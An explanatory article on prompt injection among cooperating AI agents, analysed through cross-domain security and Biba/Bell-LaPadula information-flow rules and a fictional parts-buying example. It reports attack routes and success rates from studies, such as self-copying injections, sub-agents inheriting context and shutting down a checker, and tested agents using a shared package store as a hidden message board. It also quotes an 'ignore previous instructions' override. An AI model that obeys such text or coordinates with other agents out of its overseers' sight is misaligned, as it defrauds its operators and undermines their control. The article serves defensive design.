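# One-way channels and information-flow policy for AI agents that exchange messages

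## Security domains, AI agents and injected instructions

Cross-domain security means controlling what information passes between computer systems with different security rules. For example, a defence ministry may run one network for secret planning and another for ordinary office work, but its staff still need weather reports on the first and cleared documents on the second. Engineers connect such networks with one-way hardware, software that inspects every message, and labels on the data, and each connection needs formal approval before use. Defence and intelligence bodies have been the main users, according to *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The centre now recommends the approach to any organisation that expects targeted attacks and would suffer great harm from a successful one.

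AI agents raise the same problem in offices that have no secret networks. One agent might read mail from strangers and pass what it finds to a second agent, which sees private files. The second agent then sends orders to a third, which can spend money. The agents write these messages in ordinary language. Whether the older tools help depends first on what an agent does with a message it receives.

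### How agents work and exchange messages

An agent is a language model that can call tools, keep memory and send messages to other agents. The model itself only produces text. Software around it supplies a prompt, which is a single text containing the developer's instructions, the task, notes from memory and the tool results so far. If the model's continuation has the form of a tool call (open this page, send this email), the software executes the call, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final answer.

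Delegation uses the same loop. One agent writes a task as a message, and the software puts that message into a second agent's prompt. The second agent's answer then goes into the first agent's prompt, including any text the second agent copied or paraphrased from outside sources. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom note that some systems also create new sub-agents for parts of a task. They warn that if agent A fully trusts agent B, an attacker who compromises B can also reach A.

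In the running example, a company that buys machine parts has three agents and deals with a supplier that has one.

| Agent | Owner | What it takes in | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | the company | outside email and web pages | report to Planner |
| Planner | the company | Reader's reports, private files, the supplier's quotes | decide what to do, answer the supplier, send orders to Payer |
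| Payer | the company | Planner's orders | move money |
| Supplier's agent | the supplier | unknown to the company | send quotes in free text |

A thief emails the company in the supplier's name, asking it to change the bank details it holds for that supplier. If Planner accepts the change, Payer will send the payment for the next invoice to the thief's account, and every step will look routine. The company cannot discard all such emails, because suppliers do sometimes change banks.

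### Security domains and the links between them

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) defines a security domain as a system or set of systems that operates under one consistent security policy and belongs to, or answers to, one organisation. The agency's current glossary, *Cyber security terminology* (2026), requires only a consistent policy. The older definition suits agents better because it puts the supplier's agent outside the company's domain, whatever policy the supplier says it follows.

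The company's own three agents share an owner, and if the company writes a single policy for all of them, they form a single domain that contains both strangers' email and the bank login. The six agencies advise against this and recommend separate domains for high-risk agents, with duties divided among roles such as orchestrator, reader and actuator (the part that acts). Reader, Planner and Payer follow that division, and from here on each counts as a domain with its own policy.

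When two domains are connected, the more trusted one is the high side and the other is the low side. The internet also counts as a domain, with no defined policy and no bound on the risk. The terms "high" and "low" come from settings where secrecy mattered most, and the Australian Signals Directorate acknowledges that they fit less well where the main worry is tampering. Payer, for example, holds hardly any secrets, so it ranks below Planner on secrecy, but of the three agents it most needs its input to come from a reliable source.

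A cross-domain solution is an assured system that controls what passes between two security domains. "Assured" means that engineers designed, built and tested it for a stated use, giving high confidence that it will work as expected. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *cross domain solution* defines it less strictly, as a controlled interface of one or more devices that lets people or machines access or transfer information between domains. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026), which uses the stricter definition, requires organisations to put a cross-domain solution between any SECRET or TOP SECRET network and every network in another domain.

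A firewall filters network traffic by rules, typically based on the traffic's source, destination and protocol. A data diode is hardware that carries data in only one direction. A guard inspects each message and passes, changes or blocks it. A full cross-domain solution usually combines several such components. It lets through only data that fits a predefined rule, whereas an ordinary network gateway permits many services and mostly controls connections.

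### Three threats, on networks and among agents

The Australian Signals Directorate lists three first-order threats to a domain that needs this sort of protection. All three carry over to agents.

The first is that someone on the low side, on purpose or by accident, sends malicious content to the high side and damages its integrity or availability. In the example, the email about bank details enters through Reader, reaches Planner inside a report, and leads to a wrong payment.

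The second problem is that secrets can leak out, which needs no outside attacker. Someone with access to the high side lets data reach the low side, again on purpose or by accident. Planner can do this during an ordinary negotiation. Its prompt contains the company's highest acceptable price, and it answers the supplier's agent in free text, so a sentence meant to explain why an offer is too high may reveal that price.

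The third threat combines the other two. An attacker on the low side sends in malicious software that sends secrets back out along the return path. Against agents, a written instruction can replace the software. The thief's email could also ask for a copy of the current contract "for our records", and Planner could attach the file to its next message. Reader's web access is a return path too, because the address of a page it requests can contain text from a private file. Preventing this combination is one of the main reasons for using diodes, which the Australian Signals Directorate says make it harder for an intruder to get in and take data out by the same route.

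Harmful content looks different in the two settings. On a network, it is often a program, or a file that breaks its own format to exploit a flaw in the software that opens it. An inspector can check such a file against the format's specification. The email about bank details is a polite, grammatical request that breaks no format, and whether it does harm depends on how a model treats it.

### Why a model does not separate data from instructions

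Prompt injection is text that a model was meant to read as data but follows as an instruction. The term dates from 2022. Security researchers call it indirect when the attacker has no access to the system and leaves the text where the system will pick it up. The standard British account is *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, from December 2025, by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research. It gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model acts on that line instead of treating it as data.

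Security engineers have seen this kind of mistake before with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. For years, many websites built their queries by pasting a visitor's input into the middle of a command. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL into a form could make the database execute it. The fix was the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the input separately, and the database engine never interprets the input as a command, whatever it contains. This works because the engine handles commands and values quite differently.

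A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. According to David C, nothing in this process separates instructions from data. Developers can train a model to prioritize certain instructions, mark untrusted passages, or search for known attacks. He regards all of these as attempts to impose that distinction on a technology that lacks it, and concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way SQL injection was.

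Developers do label the text that models receive. They wrap each stretch of the prompt in role tags, which mark it as system instructions, the user's words, the model's own reasoning or tool output, and they train the model to rank these sources by authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how closely the model's internal representation of text follows these tags. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in each of the different tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from the model's internal activations. Because only the tags varied, the classifier could not rely on differences in the text itself. They then applied it to text whose style contradicted its tag. When passages sounded like a model's reasoning but carried the user tag, the classifier gave an average probability of 85% that they were reasoning and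 only 2% that they were user text.

David C's statement needs a small correction. The tags do leave a trace in the model, since the classifier learned to detect it. But the wording outweighs that trace when the two conflict, and the attacker chooses the wording of an injected message. The effect also predicts behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, Ye and colleagues found that the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

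Plain injected commands mostly failed in the researchers' tests, succeeding 0–2% of the time on every model but one, where the figure was 26%. When the researchers added text in the style of the model's own reasoning, success rose to between 56% and 70%. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well score differently. Even so, the gap between the two attacks suggests that the models had learned to recognise familiar attacks, which is a weaker defence than identifying where a text came from and offers no guarantee. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the goal as a model that can read untrusted content for information while the content cannot change goals, permissions or tool policies. According to the survey, delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful but do not make a hard boundary.

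### The confused deputy

David C proposes that engineers stop treating prompt injection as a form of code injection and instead treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase goes back to *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 essay by the programmer Norm Hardy, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system gave it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing records were lost.

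Every line of code was correct, but the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and that of the user who ran it, and could not specify which one it was using for which file. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two authorities, then found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy favoured the capability, a token that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user gives the compiler a token for the output file, and the compiler uses that token to write the user's output. A user with no right to write to the billing file has no token for it to give.

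Planner is the same kind of deputy. It acts with the company's authority, but a thief wrote part of its prompt. The six agencies describe a similar case, in which a procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and other agents gradually start to rely on its output. An attacker who compromises one minor tool can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out each action.

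Hardy's solution only partly applies to language models. A compiler can keep two tokens separate by storing them in different variables, but a model works from a single prompt that contains both the company's instructions and the thief's. David C therefore calls the model inherently confusable and argues that designers should limit what a confused model can do instead of hoping to prevent the confusion. He recommends deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary program code outside the model that restricts its actions. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he adds, it may be a poor use for a language model. The six agencies are stricter and would confine agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out Payer.

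David C also passes on a rule from an online exchange between two developers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The rule barely affects Reader, which has few privileges to lose. But once Planner's prompt contains a report on the thief's email, Planner should have only the powers the company would give that email's sender, so it should not see private files or order payments. That would stop the theft, but it would also stop legitimate work, since genuine invoices and quotes come from outside too. The company needs Planner to use what outsiders write without obeying it, and each mechanism in the following sections is some form of attempt to make that possible.

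Each mechanism can be judged by whether it stops the payment to the account named in the email and whether it stops private files from leaving the company by any route, including a reply to the supplier's agent or a web request. A mechanism can pass one test and fail the other. Cutting all the connections would pass both, so it also matters how many honest invoices still get paid and how many real quotes still get an answer.

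## How an injected instruction spreads from agent to agent

The thief's email leads to a payment only if Reader repeats the request to use new bank details in its report, Planner accepts the report as another agent's work, and Payer carries out Planner's payment order. Shared memory can replace any of these messages. If Reader saves the new account number in a notes file that all three agents use, Planner may find it there weeks later with no sign that it came from an email.

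Reader can pass on the request without being fooled. If it accurately summarizes the email as "The supplier asks us to change its bank details", the request still reaches an agent with more power.

### What counts as a successful attack

An agent can be influenced by an injected instruction, forward it or act on it. These are separate events, and researchers have measured different ones. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tested groups of five agents and counted an agent as infected once its output contained a planted codeword. That rule would also count an agent that quoted the codeword in a warning to the other agents.

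*AgentWorm* (2026) separately measures whether the instruction gets into an agent's file of standing instructions, whether the agent acts on it, and whether the agent passes it on. On average, the instruction failed to get into the file in 23% of trials. With some models, agents passed the instruction on more often than they acted on it, because filters on their tools blocked the harmful action but not ordinary conversation. A company that saw only the blocked action might think it had stopped the attack, even though the next agent already had the instruction.

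Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) built 20 simulated workplace tasks for *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*. They counted as harm only forbidden actions that an agent carried out, as recorded in a log the agent could not edit. In one condition, the agent took over work that another model had left unfinished just before a forbidden step. Across four model set-ups, agents did harm in 0–5% of normal tasks and in 40–95% of these takeovers. The takeovers also produced more harm than a direct request for the same forbidden action, by 5 to 45 percentage points. So a model that refuses a direct request may still carry out the same action when it looks like work in progress. The samples were small, with one run of each task per condition, and the unfinished work appeared in the agent's own history, where it may influence the agent more than a message from another agent would.

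### Fourteen routes through one system

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) reports the broadest set of measurements, from attacks on a system of six agents that analyses company filings. An orchestrator divides up the work and combines the results. The other five agents retrieve documents, run code, analyse data, check compliance with regulations and write the output. Paul and Nandy listed 14 routes by which an instruction could enter the system or move through it, and prepared 50 attack texts for each. An attack counted as successful if the targeted agent acted outside its permitted scope. The agents' prompts already included an instruction to reject unauthorised requests.

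| Where the instruction travels | Success by route | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | overriding the orchestrator's instructions 22%; posing as a system message 18%; changing the task midway 16% | 19% |
| Tool results | retrieved documents 48%; replies from outside services 44%; tool descriptions 42%; unexpected fields in tool output 38% | 43% |
| Messages between agents | instructions inside an agent's answer 36%; imitation of system formatting 34%; overlong messages that crowd out the receiver's instructions 28%; delegation outside the planned path 26% | 31% |
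| The orchestrator's coordination | sending tasks to the wrong agent 32%; corrupting the combined result 28%; keeping a workflow from stopping 24% | 28% |

The average over all 14 routes was 31.2%. Tool results, which Reader handles constantly, were the most dangerous channel. Messages between agents were second, and they never pass through a filter at the system's outer edge.

These rates are somewhat high for current systems, because Paul and Nandy tested three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) and reported the highest rate of the three for each route. The company also cannot multiply the rates to estimate how often an email leads to a payment, because an agent that exceeds its scope has not necessarily forwarded anything.

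The researchers then added four defences, all of them outside the models' prompts:

- **Message signing.** Each message carries a cryptographic signature that identifies the sender, with a record of the task and of every agent that contributed earlier. The receiver sets unsigned messages aside.
- **Boundary checks.** Software compares everything that enters or leaves an agent with the expected format, limits its length, and runs a small classifier trained to tell instructions from data.
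- **Tool permissions.** The infrastructure restricts each agent to the tools its role needs, whatever its prompt says.
- **Anomaly detection.** A separate monitor compares the pattern of messages (who writes to whom, how much and in what order) with the pattern the task should produce.

| Defence | User's request | Tool results | Messages between agents | Orchestrator's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
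| Written rules in prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Boundary checks | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tool permissions | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that average success fell from 31.2% to 4.2% with all four in place. The rates they give by category average about 3.2%, not 4.2%, but the fall is large either way. The four together added 225 milliseconds to a workflow that took 4.8 seconds, and the classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content.

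The result for signing is hard to apply to the machine-parts company. Reader's report would have a valid signature because Reader wrote it, even though it contained the thief's request. A signature stops an outsider from posing as Reader or forging Planner's approval, but it doesn't make Reader's sources trustworthy. The record of earlier contributors could help if Planner treats a report drawn from outside email differently from one drawn from the company's own files.

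The other defences have gaps here too. Boundary checks covered messages between agents, but attacks through those messages succeeded 31% of the time both with and without the checks. Tool permissions would stop Reader from paying the thief, but they wouldn't stop Payer, whose job is to pay. Paul and Nandy used a fixed set of attack texts and warn that an attacker who adapts to the defences may do better.

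### Sub-agents that inherit memory and authority

Some agents create others while they work. Suppose Planner starts a sub-agent to check a delivery date. The sub-agent needs only an order number and access to one website, but the software may give it Planner's logins and whole conversation, including the report on the thief's email.

Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, found this behaviour in OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for personal agents. A sub-agent that holds a continuing conversation starts with a copy of its parent's full context and, by default, can use every tool except those for managing sessions. In one test, the researchers told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever a particular word came up. They then created a sub-agent to tell jokes about history and sent it a message containing the word, and it read out the file. Because the researchers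 gave the first instruction themselves, the test shows that a sub-agent inherits a rule its parent has adopted, but not whether the parent would adopt the same rule from a stranger's email.

Copying also makes a mistake harder to undo. If an employee spots the fraud and corrects Planner, a sub-agent created an hour earlier still has the old version and may act on it. Cai and colleagues showed a related failure in which the main agent certified a shared file as safe while a sub-agent was changing it. In another test, one sub-agent followed a message's instruction to shut down a second sub-agent, although only their common parent should have had that power. Such a shutdown would matter most if the second sub-agent's job was to check payments.

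The same weaknesses appeared with models from five other vendors, so Cai and colleagues blame the framework. They also examined two other frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, which start each sub-agent from a prompt written for its role. Less text carries over that way, though the researchers attribute this more to the frameworks having fewer features than to deliberate security design. They give no success rates, so the work shows that these failures can happen, but not how often.

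Cai and colleagues propose remedies for these failures but did not measure them. A registry would record a fixed list of each sub-agent's powers when its parent creates it, and software would check every tool call against that list. A parent could never grant a power it lacked. The sub-agent would receive only the parts of its parent's memory that suit its role, and would check a shared log of corrections before using any of them. These remedies all depend on someone labelling each part of the memory correctly as the parent writes it, a problem they leave to future work.

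### Self-copying prompts

An injected instruction spreads further if it also tells each agent to repeat it. Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested such instructions in *Prompt Infection*, using chains of agents in which the first read an outside document and the rest refined its output. A scam or similar attack succeeded if the last agent produced the harmful output without revealing the instruction that caused it. Data theft required three agents to cooperate: one to read the injected text, one to fetch the data and one to write code that sent the data out.

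When every agent could see the full message history, self-copying text for scams and similar attacks succeeded more often than text that did not copy itself. The success rate was about 14% higher with GPT-4o and about three times as high with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. In longer chains, copying made data theft less successful because each agent had an extra step to perform correctly. When agents saw only part of the history, the self-copying attack succeeded about 20% less often, but the non-copying version rarely got past two agents. GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 at recognising the attack, but once it accepted the text, it copied it more accurately and followed the instructions more reliably.

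Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. The injected text spread from a single affected agent to all 10 agents in the smallest town in about five turns, and to all 50 in the largest in about eleven. It spread like this only when the agents' memory systems rated it as important. Otherwise it died out after about three turns.

As a defence, the researchers put the sending agent's name in front of every message. This cut the attack's success by only 5%, which fits the later finding by Ye and colleagues that wording can outweigh a tag. When the researchers also marked text from other agents with a special symbol, the combination stopped every attack they tried, but they had written those attacks by hand.

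The 2024 attacks moved through direct messages. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) points out that they did not persist from one session to the next. Newer agents keep files between sessions, so an injected instruction can persist in them. In *AgentWorm*'s tests, every instruction that entered an agent's standing file was still there after five restarts.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) went further and removed direct messages. It simulated groups of people who each had a private assistant and exchanged ordinary documents. An affected assistant wrote the attacker's goal into a document for its user, and a colleague's assistant picked it up when asked to read the file. The experiments covered four newer models. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98% of assistants remembered the goal and 71% also remembered how to pass it on. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 38% and 32%. Once the goal had reached one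 assistant, the estimated chance of each further hop ranged from 0.71 for Luna to 0.98 for DeepSeek.

Attacking the stronger models took far more work. The researchers needed 4,002 trial jobs to find a text that spread reliably among Luna assistants, and they gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. The main version of the attack also depended on an outside server run by the attacker, which a company could cut off by blocking unapproved outgoing connections. Human effort may not always be necessary. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, OpenAI has reported that self-copying injections emerged during adversarial training of its models, with no effects outside simulated tools.

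### A simple model of spread

Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, the average number of new cases that each case causes. Wu and colleagues apply it to agents. In the simplest version,

R = d × q

where d is the number of other agents that an affected agent messages, and q is the probability that each recipient accepts the instruction and passes it on in turn.

If each affected agent messages 3 others and each accepts with probability 0.4, then R, the average number of agents each one affects, is 1.2. The average number of new cases grows by a fifth each round, to about six in the tenth round. The injection could still die out. There is about a 22% chance (0.6³) that all three of the first recipients refuse, and about a 56% chance that the injection dies out at some point. If the probability of acceptance drops to 0.3, R is 0.9 and the injection eventually dies out, after affecting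 an average of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 agents, including the first.

The calculation assumes that every affected agent has the same number of recipients, that none of them already has the instruction, and that each recipient accepts it independently with the same probability. It also treats accepting and forwarding as one event, so Wu and colleagues' rates of 40–95% for harmful actions are not estimates of q. Real groups are smaller and less uniform. In simulations with 30 assistants, *Share-Borne AI Virus* found that each early case caused 1.3 to 2.1 others, and that this number fell below 1 as fewer unaffected assistants remained. More than half of the affected assistants infected nobody, while the most active fifth caused 69% of the transmissions. The network's structure therefore matters, as it does for the spread of labels, and cutting the links of a widely read agent helps more than cutting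 those of one that few others read.

Removing one of the three links in the example lowers R from 1.2 to 0.8 and the average total to 5 agents, without improving the model. Training the model to be more suspicious also lowers R, but an attacker can keep rewriting the text until q rises again, as the 4,002 trials with Luna illustrate. Rewriting the text cannot restore a removed link. When models accept nearly everything they read, defenders can control little besides the links. At a q of 0.98, R stays below 1 only if each affected agent has, on average, no more than about one new recipient.

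The machine-parts company can still be robbed even when the reproduction number is low. Its agents form a short chain in which Reader writes to Planner and Planner writes to Payer, so an injection cannot multiply and soon has no more agents to reach. But if Planner accepts the false bank details with probability 0.3 and Payer always obeys Planner, three in ten such emails end in a theft. The company has to block the path from strangers' text to the payment, even if few agents lie along it.

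### Links that nobody planned

A company can remove a link between agents only if it knows the link exists. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that OpenAI was testing in supposed isolation used a shared store of software packages as a message board in July 2026, and some adopted goals from one another during a break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. No outside attacker had planted instructions. The agents had started the first such board in May without exploiting a security flaw, using shared credentials for the store that OpenAI had given them. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used the July board.

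Wu and colleagues looked for similar paths in public software for testing agents. One widely used tool runs each agent in its own container, a software environment meant to keep programs apart, but connects the containers to a shared network by default. The researchers used this network to pass three fresh pieces of data from one container to another. The same kind of transfer failed in a second tool, which gave each project its own network. Switching off the receiving container's network in the first tool closed the path, and the container could still run its local work.

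## Which way messages may flow: secrecy and integrity rules

Once a company has found the links between its agents, it has to decide which way each link may carry messages. American computer scientists worked out exact rules for this in the 1970s, when the military wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. The rules compare a label on a message's source with a label on its destination and ignore the message's content, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording it.

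### Secrecy: no reading up, no writing down

The best-known secrecy rules come from the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor, where Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, presented a mathematical model of a secure computer. The model has subjects, which act on behalf of users, and objects, such as files, printers and stored programs. An agent is a subject, and another agent's inbox is an object. Each has a secrecy level, written S here. Agent a may read object o only if

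S(o) ≤ S(a)

and may write to o only if

S(a) ≤ S(o)

The first rule, no reading up, stops subjects from reading files above their clearance. The second, no writing down, is needed because a program might not do what its user wants. A program allowed to read a secret file could contain hidden code that copies it somewhere public. Planner has the same weakness, since an injected instruction could make it attach a contract to a reply.

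Bell (1974), in a later volume of *Secure Computer Systems*, gave each subject a current level, so the system could check most requests with a single comparison instead of examining every open file. Bell also separated writing from appending, or adding to an object without seeing it. A subject may write only to objects at its current level, but may append to objects at that level or higher. A message between agents is an append, since the sender adds text to the receiver's prompt without reading the rest of it.

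Bell exempted "trustworthy" subjects from the second rule, but only after someone had shown that they would not leak information this way. Nobody can show that for a model that follows injected instructions, so Planner does not qualify for the exemption.

These rules do not stop the thief's email. A stranger with no clearance may append to Planner's inbox, because information that moves upward reveals no secrets.

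### Integrity: the rules turned upside down

Some information needs protection from tampering even though it is not secret. A database of national transport routes, for example, may serve many harmless programs and the logistics software an army depends on in an emergency. Everyone should be able to read it but almost nobody should be able to change it, and a single secrecy level cannot enforce both. Ken Biba therefore gave subjects and objects a second level for integrity, written I here. According to Young's *Foundations of Computer Security*, Biba proposed three policies in 1977. All three forbid writing up, so a may write to o only if I(o) ≤ I(a). They differ over reading, and according to lecture slides from Purdue University, each is based on a different assumption about the reader.

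| Policy | What agent a may read | Effect on a's level | Assumption about the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | only objects with I(a) ≤ I(o) | none | bad input may contaminate it |
| Low-water mark | anything | I(a) becomes the lower of I(a) and I(o) | bad input may contaminate it, but it adds no bad information of its own |
| Ring | anything | none | it processes every input correctly |

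Strict integrity reverses the two Bell–LaPadula rules, forbidding reading down and writing up. Young reports that it was the only one of the three with much lasting influence, and it is what people usually mean by "the Biba model."

A company adopts the ring policy, perhaps without noticing, when it lets Planner read strangers' text, leaves Planner's authority unchanged and relies on training to make it ignore injections. The policy assumes that an agent can read untrusted text without being misled by it, and this assumption failed in Paul and Nandy's tests.

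### Labels for mixed information

Planner's answer to a supplier may draw on last year's contract, a delivery schedule and the supplier's own quote. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, worked out which label such a mixture needs. Let A → B mean that information labelled A may flow to a place labelled B, and let A ⊕ B, the join of A and B, be the label of anything computed from both. A value computed from sources with labels A₁ to Aₙ may go to a place labelled B only if

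A₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Aₙ → B

Denning showed that the labels then form a lattice, in which any two labels have a join, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. The argument is that the rules must be consistent. If information may flow from A to B and from B to C, a rule against sending it from A to C would be pointless, because it could go through B. Combined information must also be at least as restricted as each of its parts. If Planner could send out a summary of the contract and an email but not a summary of the contract alone, it could evade the restriction by summarising the contract with an empty email.

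Some labels have no ranking between them. In Denning's example of medical, financial and criminal records, a file that combines medical and financial information may go only to places that accept both. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar secrecy label for agents, which lists who may read a document. When documents are combined, only people on every source's list may read the result. Such a label would stop Planner from using one supplier's quote in a message to a competitor. Labels that only distinguish public from private cannot express that restriction.

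Information can also flow when nobody copies it. Suppose b starts at 1 and a program contains the line "if a = 0 then b := 0". Afterwards b reveals whether a was zero, even if the program skipped the assignment. Denning calls this an implicit flow. Planner causes one whenever it compares an offer with its highest acceptable price and answers yes or no. If the supplier's agent knows that the limit is one of 128 whole-euro amounts, it can find the exact limit from seven truthful answers by halving the range each time. Each answer needs a label at least as restrictive as the limit's because it depends on the limit, even though Planner never writes the number.

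### Every flow in the purchasing example

The company needs separate labels for secrecy and integrity. Ray (2018), in lecture notes from Colorado State University, explains that if one label serves both purposes, the two sets of rules contradict each other and nothing can flow between different levels. With independent labels, information may flow from x to y only if

S(x) ≤ S(y) and I(x) ≥ I(y)

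A mixture takes the highest secrecy and the lowest integrity among its sources. If secrecy is either public or private and integrity is either outside or company, there are four combined labels, which form a lattice. Public information from the company, such as its standard terms of purchase, is at the bottom and may flow anywhere. Private information mixed with outside text is at the top and may flow only to places with the same label. The other two labels, public outside text and private company information, are not ranked against each other, so information may not flow between them in either direction.

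Strangers, websites, the supplier's agent, the bank and Reader have the label public/outside. Planner and the company's files are private/company. Payer is public/company, because it holds hardly any secrets but needs reliable orders.

| Flow | Secrecy rule | Integrity rule | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email and web pages to Reader | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Reader's web requests to websites | allowed | allowed | allowed |
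| Reader's reports to Planner | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| Planner's questions to Reader | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
| Private files to Planner | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Supplier's quotes to Planner | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| Planner's answers to the supplier's agent | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
| Planner's orders to Payer | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
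| Payer's confirmations to Planner | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Payer's payments to the bank | allowed | allowed | allowed |

The thief gets no money and no private file leaves the company. But Planner sees no invoices or quotes and cannot answer the supplier or order a payment. Changing Payer's label to private/company would allow Planner's orders to reach it, but the secrecy rule would then block the payment itself, since a payment reveals to the bank whom the company pays and how much.

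### Why both rules together mean isolation

The same conflict arises wherever the inside is both more secret and more trusted than the outside. The secrecy rule blocks only outgoing messages, because S(inside) is higher than S(outside), and the integrity rule blocks only incoming ones, because I(outside) is lower than I(inside). Enforcing both rules without exceptions therefore blocks all messages between the two. Independent labels help only where the two rankings differ, as they do for Payer.

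In *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), Goguen and Meseguer reached the same result without ranking anything. They considered what each user can observe instead of regulating who reads or writes which file. One group of users is noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second sees. SRI, the research institute where both worked, applies the idea to whole security domains, requiring that no action in one domain influence what the other sees afterwards.

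To state this exactly, take any history w of commands that users have given a system, and let purge(w, G) be the same history without the commands from group G. Then G does not interfere with user u if, for every possible w,

output(w, u) = output(purge(w, G), u)

For the payment test, G is everyone outside the company and the output is the list of payments. To pass, Payer must make exactly the same payments as it would if no outsider had ever written. For the secrecy test, G is everyone inside the company and the output is whatever the supplier's agent and outside websites see. Goguen and Meseguer call a group isolated when it does not interfere with the rest and the rest do not interfere with it. The secrecy rule requires the first condition, and the integrity rule requires the second.

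Complete noninterference is the wrong goal for a company that buys things, since a genuine invoice should change what Payer does. Goguen and Meseguer's notation can also express limited influence, where two groups affect each other only through a named set of commands. They preferred this to the usual practice of exempting certain "trusted processes" from the rules, and considered it needlessly dangerous to let any part of a system act without restriction. For the company, the hard part is then choosing those commands and checking what passes through them.

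Testing cannot establish noninterference for a language model, because the equation covers every possible history. A model also samples its text at random, so a test would have to compare output probabilities instead of single outputs. The dependable way to keep an email from influencing Payer is to keep everything derived from that email out of Payer's prompt.

### The low-water mark and a model's context

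Under strict integrity, Planner could not open Reader's report at all. The low-water-mark policy lets Planner read it but removes some of its authority, much as Willison and Bista's rule would. Planner starts with company integrity and, as far as integrity is concerned, may send orders to Payer. Once it reads a report that draws on outside email, its level becomes

I(Planner) = min(company, outside) = outside

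and it can no longer write to Payer, whose level is still company.

Adding more agents to the chain does not help the attacker. After reading something, an agent's integrity level is no higher than that of what it read, and the agent can write only to places at or below its own level. Integrity therefore never rises along any path of reads and writes. An order derived from the thief's email stays at the outside level even if Reader summarised the email accurately and ten other agents reworded the summary.

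For ordinary software, this policy is often too cautious. A program can keep a stranger's file in one variable and compute a payment from another, and Denning proposed a way for a compiler to check that the file never affects the payment. No comparable check exists for a language model. Any token in its prompt can affect the next token it generates, and role tags do not reliably prevent this. Treating the whole context as contaminated is therefore much more accurate for Planner than for a conventional program.

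Several recent agent designs follow this reasoning. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) describe it in Biba's terms: an agent that reads untrusted data drops to a lower integrity level and may not authorise a high-integrity action. Fides, a system by Costa and colleagues, similarly blocks consequential actions when the context contains untrusted data.

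The policy's main drawback, which Biba identified, is that a subject can disable itself by reading the wrong thing and can recover only by starting over. Planner would have to restart with an empty context. The company would also have to label stored notes, or a restarted Planner could read the thief's account number from a file and treat it as the company's own. A sub-agent that receives a copy of Planner's context, as in OpenClaw, must also receive Planner's current level. Biba's rule that a subject may start only subjects at or below its own level would prevent a contaminated Planner from creating a clean helper to give Payer the order.

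An outsider can also exploit this drawback, because any email that reaches Planner takes away its power to order payments. A competitor could delay the company's business by sending a stream of harmless messages. The company could limit this by using a new instance of Planner for each task. An instance that read only company files would keep its integrity and could handle rent and other regular bills, but not a new invoice.

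In their threat model, Narisetty and colleagues make the simpler assumption that other agents' earlier output and all stored memory are untrusted. The company would then not need to track each agent's level, but Payer would reject orders even from an instance of Planner that had read nothing from outside.

Biba also described a version that blocks nothing and only records the lowest integrity of anything that could have influenced an object. At this company, every invoice payment would carry the outside mark, so the record would be more useful to investigators after a theft than to a clerk deciding which payments to check.

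### Clark and Wilson: trusted records from untrusted input

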